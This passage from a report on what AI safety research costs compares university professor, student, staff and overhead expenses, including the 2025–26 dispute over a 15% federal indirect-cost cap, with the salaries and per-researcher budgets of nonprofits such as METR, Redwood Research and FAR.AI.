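|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $131,032 | $37,038 | $222,230 |
| Associate professor | $149,014 | $42,121 | $252,728 |
| Full professor | $203,943 | $57,648 | $345,887 |

Private universities pay more. The median for full professors in their computer science departments is about $230,000, or $390,000 for a full year with benefits. The 90th percentile is about $491,000. These figures may still understate the cost of a well-known AI professor, because the survey uses departments' average salaries, which are lower than those of the best-paid individuals.

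If a foundation had to pay for the whole year, a full professor would cost nearly as much as the hypothetical nonprofit scientist, whose $300,000 salary came to $360,000 with benefits.

Federal funders limit how much of a professor's salary they pay. The National Science Foundation, which supports much of US academic computer science, normally pays for no more than two months of a professor's salary a year across all its grants. NIH instead limits the rate of pay. The limit for fiscal year 2026 is $228,000 a year, or $19,000 a month, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The median full professor in the survey earns $22,660 a month, so for two months NIH would pay $38,000 and the university would pay the remaining $7,321. The median assistant and associate professors earn less than the limit.

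A private foundation can set its own rules and pay for a third summer month, which costs another $28,824 for a full professor. It is unclear whether this produces more research. Professors who want to do safety research may do it in the summer even without pay, in which case the grant mainly raises their income. The case for paying is stronger when the professor would otherwise spend the time consulting or working on another funder's project.

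### Paying for release from teaching

A funder can also buy a professor's time during the academic year. The grant pays the university, which excuses the professor from a course and hires someone else to teach it. Universities set their own prices, often as a percentage of the professor's nine-month salary, and a department can refuse if it needs the professor to teach.

Suppose the price is 12.5% of salary per course. For the median full professor, that is $25,493, or $32,427 with benefits. A replacement instructor probably costs much less. The survey's median nine-month salary for instructors other than teaching professors is $92,050, so one who teaches six courses a year costs $15,342 per course before benefits. On these assumptions, the department keeps about $10,000. A foundation making a large grant has some room to negotiate, particularly if the department has good instructors available.

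At this price, release from teaching costs the same per month as summer salary, but it is often the better purchase because the professor would definitely have spent that time teaching. The professor might still spend the freed time on committees or on students outside AI safety, so a funder can ask what the professor will drop and what research will replace it.

### Start-up packages

When a university hires a new professor, it usually provides a start-up package, which can pay for students, equipment, computing and a few months of summer salary until the professor wins grants. The amount varies a lot and universities seldom publish it, but the prices above allow a rough estimate for a useful package. Two MIT students for three years would cost about $498,000 at the price a grant pays. Two months of summer salary in each of two years, at the median for assistant professors in private computer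 science departments, would add $83,000. The total is about $581,000 excluding computing, or $97,000 a year if the professor stays for six years.

The university pays for a new professor's start-up package, so a funder benefits from it at no cost, and the professor may not need a grant immediately. If a foundation pays for a student in the first year, the professor can save the start-up money for later, so the number of students working that year may not change. The grant would still be useful if the package is about to run out or the professor wants a larger group.

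Some donors might do better to help pay for the package itself. An offer of several hundred thousand dollars towards an AI safety researcher's first students could sway a department choosing between that researcher and someone in another field. If it did, the university would pay the professor's nine-month salary for decades. The donation would be wasted if the department had already decided to hire the safety researcher.

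### Professors who split their time or leave

AI professors can also work outside their universities. Samuel Bowman went on leave from New York University to work at Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded the nonprofit lab Transluce. Others keep their university job and consult for outside organizations, which many universities allow for about a day a week.

Moving to a nonprofit is more financially attractive for junior professors than for senior ones. A nonprofit salary of $300,000 is 72% more than the median assistant professor would earn over twelve months at the university rate, but only 10% more than the median full professor would. Companies can offer much more, and a professor may also move for better computing or to avoid teaching.

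When a professor moves half-time to a nonprofit, the nonprofit's donors start paying for time that the university used to pay for. Half of a $300,000 salary is $150,000 a year before benefits. This can still be a good deal if the professor had been spending most of the academic year on teaching and administration, but less so if the university was already paying them to do safety research for most of the week.

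When a professor leaves, the students they supervise are also affected. A funder that has committed to supporting a PhD student at MIT for five years expects to spend about $445,000, and it generally can't move the student to the professor's new employer. Before committing, the funder should ask whether another professor in the department could take the student on, especially if the supervisor is a young professor in a popular area of AI, who is more likely to leave than most academics.

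### Staff scientists and research engineers

Staff scientists and research engineers are the university employees most like nonprofit researchers. They work full time on research, don't have to take courses and usually do little or no teaching. Grants often pay their whole salary.

In early 2026, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the best-known academic AI safety groups, advertised for an assistant research scientist at a salary of $124,200 to $156,000 (*Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*). With benefits at MIT's rate, that would cost a grant about $158,000 to $198,000. At the same rate, the software engineers that Survival and Flourishing Corp was advertising for at $250,000–350,000 would cost $318,000 to $445,000. So if a university can hire someone of similar ability, the funder saves at least $120,000 a year before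 indirect costs.

A researcher who could get $300,000 elsewhere would have to accept roughly half that to work at Berkeley. Some people will do so for academic freedom, to work with a particular professor, or as a step towards a faculty job. Engineers who will are likely to be harder to find, because publications and academic titles matter less to their careers.

Formal pay scales explain only part of the low pay. At the University of California, the scale sets a minimum for each rank and step, so a department may be able to pay more. Columbia University sets salary ranges for its full-time research staff each year. Under its *2026-27 Salary Guidelines for Officers of Research* (2026), raises for postdocs and associate research scientists depend on negotiations with their union.

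Comparisons with professors probably matter more. A staff scientist paid $300,000 would earn more than the median full professor, even at the professor's twelve-month rate of $271,924. Few department heads would want to defend that to their colleagues, even if a donor was paying. Grant funding also makes the jobs insecure. The Berkeley job was for one year, with an extension subject to performance and funding, so a candidate was comparing it with permanent jobs that also paid better.

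Perhaps as a result, computing departments have few such staff. The departments in the Computing Research Association's survey reported 233 researchers and 4,807 assistant, associate and full professors. The median researcher salary is $126,250, which is within Berkeley's range. However, the survey also describes this figure as nine-month pay.

Universities can compete more easily for people early in their careers. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Fellows Program* offers full-time research jobs at $54,600 a year for people with a bachelor's degree and $60,060 for those with a master's. With benefits at MIT's rate, they would cost about $69,000 and $76,000, which is less than a grant pays for an MIT PhD student. The fellows have less research training than most PhD students, but a full-time employee with no thesis to write could well be the better choice for running experiments or maintaining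 software. The appointments last up to three years, so the lab has to keep recruiting and training replacements.

A funder that wants a senior engineer in a university lab may need another organization to employ them, because of the university's pay structure. A nonprofit could pay the market salary and assign the engineer to the professor's group. The funder would then pay the nonprofit price for the engineer, while the university would still cover most of the professor's cost.

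## How much do indirect costs add?

At MIT in 2026–27, indirect costs on a typical federal grant add about $33,000 to the cost of a PhD student and $63,000 to the cost of a postdoc. On a grant from Coefficient Giving, they add about $8,000 for a student and $10,000 for a postdoc, because the foundation caps the indirect costs universities can charge. The difference in a postdoc's cost between the two funders is larger than the difference in cost between a postdoc and a student.

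### How the federal rate is set

A university adds up a year's shared research costs and sorts them into facilities, such as running and maintaining buildings, and administration, such as payroll and regulatory compliance. It divides the total by the direct costs that the rate will apply to, and proposes the resulting rate to the government. Either the health department or the Defense Department checks the figures and negotiates a final rate. Other federal agencies must normally accept that rate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) explains.

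University rates generally range from 30% to 70%, and the median rose from 43% in the 1980s to about 56% in 2024. In 1991, after investigations led to allegations that universities were overcharging, the White House budget office capped the administrative part at 26%. The cap does not cover facilities, so facilities must account for more than half of any university rate above 60%.

MIT's on-campus indirect cost rate for most federal research is 62% in 2026–27. The rate fell from 68% in 2010 to 50.6% in 2020 before rising again, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. The current rate is provisional, and grants may need adjusting once negotiations end, according to MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. Each percentage point adds $530 a year to the cost of the MIT student and $1,018 to the cost of the postdoc,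 so a small revision wouldn't change the totals much.

### Why a 62% rate takes about 30 cents of the dollar

In fiscal year 2025, when MIT counted only 29 cents of each federal research dollar as indirect costs, its rate was already 59%.

Most of the gap has two causes. First, the university adds the percentage to direct costs instead of taking it out of the grant. If a 59% rate applied to every direct cost, a project with $1.00 of direct costs would receive $1.59, and indirect costs would be 37% of the total.

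Second, the rate doesn't apply to tuition remission, equipment, fellowships, rent or most of the money that a university passes on to other organizations. MIT's figures imply that about 49 cents of each federal dollar went to costs that carried overhead and 22 cents to costs that didn't. The other 29 cents went to overhead itself, which was 59% of the 49 cents. With the same mix of spending, a 62% rate would bring overhead to 30 cents of each dollar.

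About 19 of MIT's 29 cents pay for facilities and equipment. The other 10 pay for services, including about 6 cents for staff who administer grants or provide support such as IT and finance.

Headline rates also exaggerate the differences between institutions. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs*, Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the National Institutes of Health, compares the 100 institutions that received the most NIH money in 2024. Their rates ran from 43% to 96.9%, but indirect costs made up between 21.8% and 37% of the money they received. The ten highest rates all belonged to independent hospitals and research institutes, which are exempt from the cap on administration.

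Applying the overhead rate to the wrong costs can be an expensive mistake. UCLA's *Graduate Student Researcher Fee Remission* (2024) tells staff to mark a student's fees as "excluded" in the budget software so that the software doesn't charge overhead on them. At MIT, charging overhead on a student's $30,024 in tuition would add $18,615 to the budget.

### One student and one postdoc under different terms

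Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of total direct costs, including tuition. A $100,000 grant can therefore include at most $9,091 of indirect costs, with the other $90,909 going to direct costs.

The National Science Foundation pays the negotiated rate on the reduced base. The table applies both sets of terms to the MIT student and postdoc, whose direct costs are $83,043 and $101,760. It also applies a 15% cap that the federal government tried to introduce in 2025.

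| Funder's terms | Student's indirect costs | Student's total | Postdoc's indirect costs | Postdoc's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 62% of the reduced base | $32,872 | $115,915 | $63,091 | $164,851 |
| Coefficient Giving, 10% of all direct costs | $8,304 | $91,347 | $10,176 | $111,936 |
| Attempted federal cap, 15% of the reduced base | $7,953 | $90,996 | $15,264 | $117,024 |

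Federal terms favor students because they exempt tuition from indirect costs. The postdoc costs 42% more than the student on a federal grant, compared with 23% more on Coefficient Giving's terms. The postdoc's indirect costs on the federal grant are almost twice the student's, but the postdoc probably doesn't use almost twice as much of the building and the grants office.

Because the bases differ, a higher percentage doesn't always mean a larger payment. For this student, Coefficient Giving's 10% equals 15.7% on the federal base. Under the attempted 15% federal cap, MIT would have received $351 less than Coefficient Giving pays for the student, but $5,088 more for the postdoc, who has no tuition.

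Other AI safety funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, set their own terms. A professor applying to either needs to find out both the indirect-cost percentage and which costs it applies to. Each percentage point on all direct costs adds $830 for the student and $1,018 for the postdoc, so a funder that allowed 20% would pay $99,652 for the student and $122,112 for the postdoc. A dollar from a company tends to buy the least research, at least at MIT, which charges its federal research rates on industry-sponsored projects too. An AI company that sponsored safety research there would normally pay close to the federal price.

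On a federal grant, indirect costs apply to all of a professor's summer pay, as they do to a postdoc's salary. Two months of summer pay for the median full professor cost $57,648 with benefits. MIT's rate raises that to $93,390 on a federal grant, compared with $63,413 under a 10% cap.

Indirect costs also nearly eliminate the cost difference between a research assistantship and a fellowship, but only under federal rules. Before overhead, a fellowship covering full tuition at MIT costs $124,632, or 50% more than an assistantship. Federal overhead is charged on the assistantship but not the fellowship, so the fellowship would cost only $8,717 more. If a foundation pays 10% overhead on everything, the fellowship costs $137,095 and is still 50% more expensive.

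Three other features of the federal base can matter for a safety project:

- A $200,000 server that counts as equipment carries no overhead on a federal grant, but it could carry $20,000 on a grant from Coefficient Giving. A budget made up mostly of equipment and tuition can therefore attract more overhead from the foundation than from the government.
- If MIT passes $300,000 of a new National Science Foundation grant to a nonprofit that employs an engineer, it charges the 62% only on the first $50,000, or $31,000. Coefficient Giving doesn't allow the university to charge anything on money it passes on.
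- MIT's federal rate for off-campus work is only 5.9%. A postdoc who qualified for it would carry $6,004 of overhead instead of $63,091. Someone would still have to pay for an office, but $57,000 a year would rent a very good desk.

### The fight over a 15% federal cap

In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health announced that it would pay universities only 15% for indirect costs, on both existing and new grants. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department announced 15% caps in April and May. A 15% cap would have cost MIT about $48,000 a year on the postdoc in the table.

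NIH's main argument for paying less overhead was that most private foundations pay much less than the government does, and universities readily accept their grants. Its notice cited the Gates Foundation, which caps overhead for universities at 10%. Coefficient Giving has the same cap. Universities had accepted these low rates for years as a concession.

Berg replies that some institutions do turn down grants with low overhead, and that others can afford to accept them because the sums are small. He imagines a university that receives $170 million a year in federal funding at a 56% overhead rate and also spends $10 million of foundation money at 15%. The foundation money brings in $1.5 million of overhead and funds $10 million of research that might not otherwise happen. Cutting the federal rate to 15% would cost the university $29 million to $35 million a year, depending on the base.

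States, universities and medical schools sued, and a federal court blocked the NIH policy on March 5, 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. The court made the order permanent in April, and an appeals court upheld it on January 5, 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), the appeals court found that the cap violated a provision that Congress had put in the health department's funding laws every year since 2018, after the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap. It also found that the cap conflicted with the department's own regulations. Only the first ground depends on Congress renewing the provision.

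The administration let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass and dropped its appeals in the cases about the other three agencies, as FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) reports. The administration gave no public reason.

Congress had meanwhile written protections for all four agencies into the 2026 funding laws. The laws require the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the Defense Department to keep applying negotiated rates as they did in fiscal year 2024. In practice, this has preserved the system of negotiated rates, but each university's rate can still change. MIT's was 59% in 2024, and the government has since approved 62%.

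The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, co-runs the AI Forge program. A separate defense law forbids the department to change its indirect cost rates until it has developed an alternative with the research community. That alternative must reduce the rate for every affected university and nonprofit compared with 2025, according to the text in APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities.

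The administration tried again in its 2027 budget request, which includes a 15% cap for NIH. Senators appear to have opposed the cap, judging by the headline of Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee has passed bills that keep negotiated rates at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. The Senate committee's 2027 bills also keep them, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (November 19, 2026).

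A less direct threat comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which proposed new rules for all federal grants in May 2026. Agencies would have to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal," and political appointees would make those decisions, according to *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026). MIT would be at a disadvantage against a university with a 45% rate, even if their projects had the same total cost. The proposal would not change the rates themselves or how universities negotiate them.

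The rules would also stop grants from paying for journal subscriptions and require researchers to get an agency's express approval before charging for conference attendance, according to a briefing by three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU (2026). The approval requirement would be especially inconvenient in AI, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and foundations might well end up paying for the travel.

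The law that funds the government until December 11, 2026 also blocks OMB from finalizing the rules until then. Some agencies started copying parts of the proposal anyway. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that more than 100 organizations complained to Congress in early November. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation had already dropped its version in late October, at least until OMB issues its own rules.

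As of early December 2026, universities can still charge their negotiated rates on federal grants, and no 15% cap is in force. If the funding law expired without a replacement, the court orders against the caps would remain. The future of the OMB rules is less certain. The Senate's bills don't block them, although Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, supports continuing to block them (Quinn (2026), *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*). I would be cautious about any federal budget that assumes free choice of conferences in 2027.

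### The universities' alternative

Universities have proposed replacing the single rate with the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. A university would then charge each project for more of the specific support it uses, such as space and regulatory compliance. Institutions could choose a detailed or a simpler version, but would have to use the same one for every federal agency. The Joint Associations Group, the coalition behind the proposal, says the change would take two years (*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on JAG Effort and FAIR Model*, 2025).

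FAIR could make some AI safety research cheaper relative to other fields. MIT currently charges the same overhead rate for a student who needs a desk and a laptop as for one who works with hazardous chemicals. If each project paid for its own space and compliance, overhead for the student with the laptop would probably fall. A project that ran its own machines on campus might save less because of the electricity and cooling they need.

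The FAIR model doesn't settle how much of the cost the government should pay, which was the issue in the fight over the cap. The coalition treats that as a separate question. OMB has objected that FAIR could increase payments to large organizations without simplifying the system, and Berg expects more paperwork, some of which could fall on researchers. Congress has said the model merits further consideration, but the 2026 laws kept the existing system. A funder can ignore FAIR when planning a grant for 2027, but probably not when planning a five-year center.

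### Is a 10% cap fair to universities?

Universities object that a cap changes who pays the costs without reducing them. MIT receives $24,568 less for the student and $52,915 less for the postdoc on Coefficient Giving's terms than it would from the National Science Foundation. Even the federal rate may not cover all indirect costs, since universities' administrative costs can exceed the 26% limit. Universities recovered only about 71% of their indirect research costs from all sponsors between 2010 and 2024, and paid the rest from other funds.

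Funders cap overhead because they want their money to go to research they chose. With $1 million, a foundation can pay for 10.9 years of an MIT student under the 10% cap, or 8.6 years at the full federal rate. For postdocs, the figures are 8.9 and 6.1 years. Some grantees like caps too, because a grants office that would refuse a professor's request for a discount will often accept a lower rate that the funder has published and applies to every university.

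Universities may also spend overhead inefficiently. A commenter on Berg's essay pointed out that real costs can still be higher than necessary, and that compliance staff get little credit for saving money. The Congressional Research Service cites a study arguing that the present system may make universities less sensitive to costs. But a foundation's cap on overhead would do little to fix this, because a university that gets most of its overhead from the government has little reason to reorganize its administration when one AI safety funder pays less.

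One extra researcher probably adds much less to a university's shared costs than the federal charge. About two-thirds of MIT's indirect costs are for facilities, and another student adds little to these if an existing lab has a spare desk. Without facilities costs, the $32,872 charge for the student falls to about $11,300, which is about $3,000 more than the $8,304 Coefficient Giving pays. The postdoc's charge falls to about $21,800, compared with the $10,176 Coefficient Giving pays. These figures are rough because they assume that administrative costs rise in proportion to spending, and one more student may add very little to those costs too.

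The argument gets weaker as the group grows, because a university can usually find a desk for one more student, but twenty researchers would need a floor of a building.

Coefficient Giving's policy defines indirect costs as general expenses that aren't allocated to a specific project, so a university may be able to budget for a lab manager or dedicated office space as a direct cost. If a lab assigns $8,000 of such costs to the MIT student, the price to the foundation rises from $91,347 to $100,147, which is still nearly $16,000 below the federal price. The Joint Associations Group notes that foundations generally allow more of these direct charges than the government does, so simply comparing 10% with 62% is somewhat unfair to the foundations.

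A 10% cap seems to me a reasonable starting point for most grants that add a student or postdoc to an established lab, provided the funder will pay for specific support when the lab needs it. A higher rate is easier to justify for a new center, or when a university would otherwise turn the grant down. At MIT, dropping the cap entirely for one postdoc would cost a foundation almost $53,000 a year, so the foundation should first ask what the university would do with the money.

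## What does a nonprofit safety researcher cost for a year?

A nonprofit has no tuition income or state funding, so its donors pay nearly the full cost of each researcher. In 2026, a nonprofit that tries to match AI companies' base pay spends roughly $500,000 to $700,000 a year per researcher, excluding computing costs. One that bases its salaries on those at other nonprofits may spend less than half as much.

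### Advertised pay

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has advertised two pay ranges for the same research job in 2026. In March, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000–450,000. By June, METR (2026) listed the same job at $285,548–503,116 in its job feed, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed about the same range in August. The higher range is the current one, and METR seems to have raised pay by 12% to 14% in the spring.

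In 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000–420,000. The midpoint of that range has since risen by 31%, from $300,000 to about $394,000, with the bottom up 59% and the top up 20%. METR offers more for some specialists, such as the $402,048–578,583 it offered in late August for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate security incidents inside AI companies.

The nonprofit lab Transluce pays about as much as METR. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* gives a range of $250,000–500,000 plus benefits.

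FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, has advertised research scientist jobs at only $120,000–190,000. That is close to the $124,200–156,000 that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI offered for a university job. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries, so its range has to cover places where salaries are much lower than in California.

The two nonprofits also compare their pay with that of different employers. According to Siviq, a site that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, FAR.AI bases salaries on pay at nonprofits of similar size, field and location. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It used to aim lower, and an older posting in its job feed compares its pay with that of Bay Area technology jobs, excluding equity. That posting lists only health insurance, disability cover and a mental health allowance as benefits. METR now also offers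 a pension match, catered lunch and dinner, relocation money and 21 weeks of parental leave.

Redwood Research gives no pay range for its open jobs. Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't give figures either. It says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the equity at frontier AI companies.

### What AI companies pay, and what equity adds

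Base salaries at METR and Transluce are similar to those at the companies they compete with. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000–500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $315,000–340,000 in San Francisco, and its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers £250,000–270,000.

| Employer and job | Advertised base pay | Equity |
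|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | no |
| Transluce, research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | no |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–190,000 | no |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $295,000–500,000 | yes |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, San Francisco | $315,000–340,000 | yes |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher, London | $325,000–351,000 | yes |

Equity is a grant of shares in the company, or rights to them, that typically vests, or becomes the employee's, in stages over about four years. Neither company's advert gives an amount, but a $1.2 million grant vesting over four years, for example, would add $300,000 a year to the $397,500 midpoint of OpenAI's range, for a total of $697,500. A METR researcher at the midpoint earns almost the same base salary and gets nothing on top. Matching the offer in cash would cost METR's donors slightly more than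 $300,000 extra a year for that one researcher.

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and their price may fall before the employee can sell them. A cautious researcher might therefore treat $300,000 of shares as equivalent to $200,000 in cash. But the shares may also rise a lot, which makes it expensive to recruit someone who already works at the company. If the $1.2 million grant has tripled in value and half of it hasn't vested, a researcher who leaves gives up $1.8 million. To replace it, a nonprofit would have to add $900,000 to the researcher's salary in each of the next two years. In practice, nonprofits instead rely on people who are willing to take less.

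In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, writes that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, partly because pay at AI companies has grown rapidly. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out some of the people most able to fund its salaries.

Hiring in London saves little on researchers who could work at Anthropic. At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic's London salary range is slightly higher than its San Francisco range. It is also four to six times what King's College London offered an AI safety postdoc. On a £260,000 salary, a British employer would pay about £38,000 ($50,000) in National Insurance, roughly three times the American payroll tax on the same pay. Resolution plans to have researchers in London, so it will have to decide whether to pay salaries closer to Anthropic's or to a university's.

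### What staff have actually received

Advertised pay ranges are wide, but most larger American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, that shows what their best-paid staff received. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives the figures from METR's return for 2024. The technical staff listed received between $144,693 and $268,462, including money from a related organization. These amounts were all below $300,000, the midpoint of the range METR advertised to research engineers that year.

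Some of these amounts may cover only part of the year. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equaled its surplus for the year, so it must have started the year with no net assets. Six of the eleven paid staff on the return received between a fifth and two-fifths of their pay from the related organization. METR probably took over the payroll during the year, and some of the other five may have been on METR's payroll for only a few months.

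Redwood Research, which works mainly on AI control, paid its staff more than METR's return suggests METR did. Its chief scientist received $314,922 in 2024 and its chief executive $272,164, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Both amounts were within $11 of the year before. In 2022, the five technical staff that Redwood named earned between $212,252 and $384,872. High pay at technical safety nonprofits therefore isn't entirely due to the 2026 funding boom, although METR's advertised range has risen a lot since 2024.

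The lower half of an advertised range would be a reasonable budget for an existing team, but the upper half is safer for a new hire who also has an offer from an AI company.

### From salary to full cost

The table below estimates the yearly cost of a researcher at a nonprofit like METR, starting from the midpoint of METR's salary range. It also estimates the cost at a cheaper nonprofit that pays $155,000, the midpoint of FAR.AI's range. Most of the other lines are assumptions.

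| Annual cost per researcher, 2026 | METR-type nonprofit | Cheaper nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $394,000 | $155,000 |
| Payroll taxes | $17,000 | $12,000 |
| Pension contribution | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| Health and other insurance | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Meals, commuting, training and equipment | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Office | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of operations staff | $71,000 | $37,000 |
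| Recruiting | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Accounting, legal help and software | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Total before computing | $607,000 | $270,000 |

Operations staff are the largest cost after the researcher's salary. METR lists 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, or 0.28 operations staff per researcher. In 2024, METR advertised a salary of $209,000–276,000 for its *Head of Operations*. The table assumes an average operations salary of $210,000, plus 20% for benefits. If the average were $150,000, the operations cost per researcher would fall to about $50,000.

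METR matches pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. That would be about $31,500 at the midpoint salary, but federal limits on employee contributions probably keep the match closer to $25,000.

The recruiting line assumes that METR spends $45,000 on each hire and that each hire stays for three years. In a December 2025 listing, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. METR also contributes to relocation and pays candidates for take-home tests and for work trials of about two days. This includes candidates it doesn't hire, so if METR flies in four people for every one it hires, it pays for four trials. If a researcher leaves after a year, the recruiting cost for that year is $45,000, three times the figure in the table.

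METR probably wouldn't have to pay the proposed $103,265 visa fee for foreign hires, because it expects it can sponsor H-1B visas outside the annual cap.

The same method gives a total of about $496,000 (1.7 times salary) at the bottom of METR's salary range and $718,000 (1.4 times salary) at the top. The multiple falls because an office and a share of the operations team cost the same whatever the researcher earns. Applying one standard percentage to every salary would therefore underestimate the cost of junior staff and overestimate the cost of senior staff.

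All of these totals are higher than the $444,000 in the invented example at the start, which included $10,000 for computing. The salary in that example was only $300,000, and its 20% for overhead is too little for an organization with as many operations staff as METR.

### How nonprofit overhead compares with a university's

In the METR-type column, the office, operations staff, recruiting and administration come to $126,000, or 26% of the researcher's pay and benefits. MIT's federal overhead rate on a postdoc is 62%, which comes to $63,091. The nonprofit spends twice as much on overhead per person, despite its much lower percentage, because its researchers and operations staff are so well paid.

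A foundation that caps university overhead at 10% may still pay all of a nonprofit's overhead without recognizing it as overhead. General support grants can pay for rent and accountants as well as research. Much of the overhead is also pay for operations staff, which is counted in the salary budget.

In a 2025 appeal for $954,800, Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers through short projects and fellowships, budgeted $60,000 for indirect expenses such as software and rent. It budgeted another $47,600 for a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that does the accounting and legal work and lends the project its tax status. Together these were 13% of the other costs. But the $691,200 for staff also included people working on core operations, so the true overhead rate was higher.

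A fiscal sponsor can still be a bargain for a small group. Apart paid its sponsor $47,600, which was 5% of Apart's budget, or about $6,000 per staff member. It would be hard to hire even a part-time accountant and a lawyer for that amount.

### Dividing a budget by its staff

The other way to estimate the cost is to divide an organization's whole budget by its number of staff. This avoids guessing at individual expenses and includes costs that a list might miss. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives both a 2026 budget and a number of full-time equivalents. Forethought studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, so it is closer to a policy institute than to a technical lab.

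For Redwood, Intellispect, a site that summarizes tax filings, gives 38 employees in 2022.

| Organization | Budget or spending | Staff | Per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2026 baseline plan | $4.1 million | 12.93 FTE | $317,000 |
| Forethought, 2026 expansion plan | $5.1 million | 16.02 FTE | $318,000 |
| Apart Research, 2025 appeal | $954,800 | 8 FTE | $119,000 |
| Redwood Research, 2022 tax return | $12.8 million | 38 employees | $336,000 |

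These figures look much lower than $607,000, but they are costs per staff member, and funders usually want the cost per researcher. If Forethought had METR's ratio of researchers to operations staff, its $317,000 per staff member would be $406,000 per researcher.

Apart's $119,000 is low mainly because its staff cost little by Californian standards, at $86,400 each. The figure also isn't the cost of a researcher-year, because Apart's staff include project managers and organizers of weekend research events, and the budget includes $156,000 for travel and other program costs, some of it for fellows. Without the program costs, the figure would be about $100,000 per staff member. Apart aims to support at least 30 part-time fellows at any time, who do much of the research but aren't among the 8 FTE. Counting their hours would further reduce the cost of an hour of research, though most of the fellows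 are much less experienced than a METR researcher.

Redwood's 2022 figure is unreliable for two reasons. First, its spending included Constellation, a Berkeley center that provides offices to several AI safety organizations, and one of Redwood's best-paid employees was the head of Constellation's operations. Second, the employee count on a Form 990 includes everyone on the payroll at any point in the year, even people who stayed for two months. Redwood's total pay averages $133,000 across the 38 people counted, well below what any of its named staff earned.

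Redwood's 2024 figures have the opposite problem. It spent $2.9 million, of which only about $742,000 was pay. Dividing total spending by the three paid people on the return gives almost $1 million each, which is too high to be the cost of a researcher. Some of the other $2.2 million may have gone to researchers who weren't formally employees, such as contractors.

Income is even less useful than spending for estimating the cost of a researcher-year. Redwood received $13.9 million in 2021 and spent $2.3 million of it. In 2024 it received $22,060 and drew on its reserves. Grant announcements can mislead in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers commitments made in 2025, when FAR.AI had a little over 30 staff. Dividing the total by the number of staff gives about $1 million each, but this overstates the annual cost per person because the money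 also supports FAR.AI's work on building the field, and funders often commit money for several years at a time. FAR.AI also passed on $1.46 million to researchers elsewhere in 2024.

Nonprofits also budget for computing differently. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 computing grant separately from general support, while Resolution's main grant includes computing. METR uses free access from AI companies for some of its work, so its spending doesn't include the value of that access.

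Adding up METR's and Redwood's staff might count one person twice, because METR's list of technical staff includes the person whom Coefficient Giving describes as Redwood's chief scientist.

### Does the list of costs miss anything?

METR's 2024 return suggests that the $607,000 estimate leaves out a lot of spending. METR spent $8.2 million that year, including about $4.1 million on pay, so its total spending was about twice its pay. In the METR-type column above, pay for the researcher and a share of the operations staff comes to $453,000, and the total is only 1.3 times that. At METR's 2024 ratio, the total would be about $914,000.

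Computing, travel, contractors and the cost of setting up a new organization probably explain most of the difference. METR's 2024 advert for research engineers mentions preparing data with the help of many human workers, who may not have been on the payroll. The estimate also leaves out leadership and policy staff.

Adding one more researcher probably costs less than $914,000, since some of this spending was for specific projects and some won't recur. A donor who covers a large part of METR's budget should still expect a cost per researcher well above $607,000.

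### The cost of one more researcher

A nonprofit with spare desks and operations staff could add a METR-type researcher for just under $500,000, which is the total without the office, operations and administration lines. But at METR's ratio, it needs another operations employee, at about $252,000, for every three or four researchers it adds.

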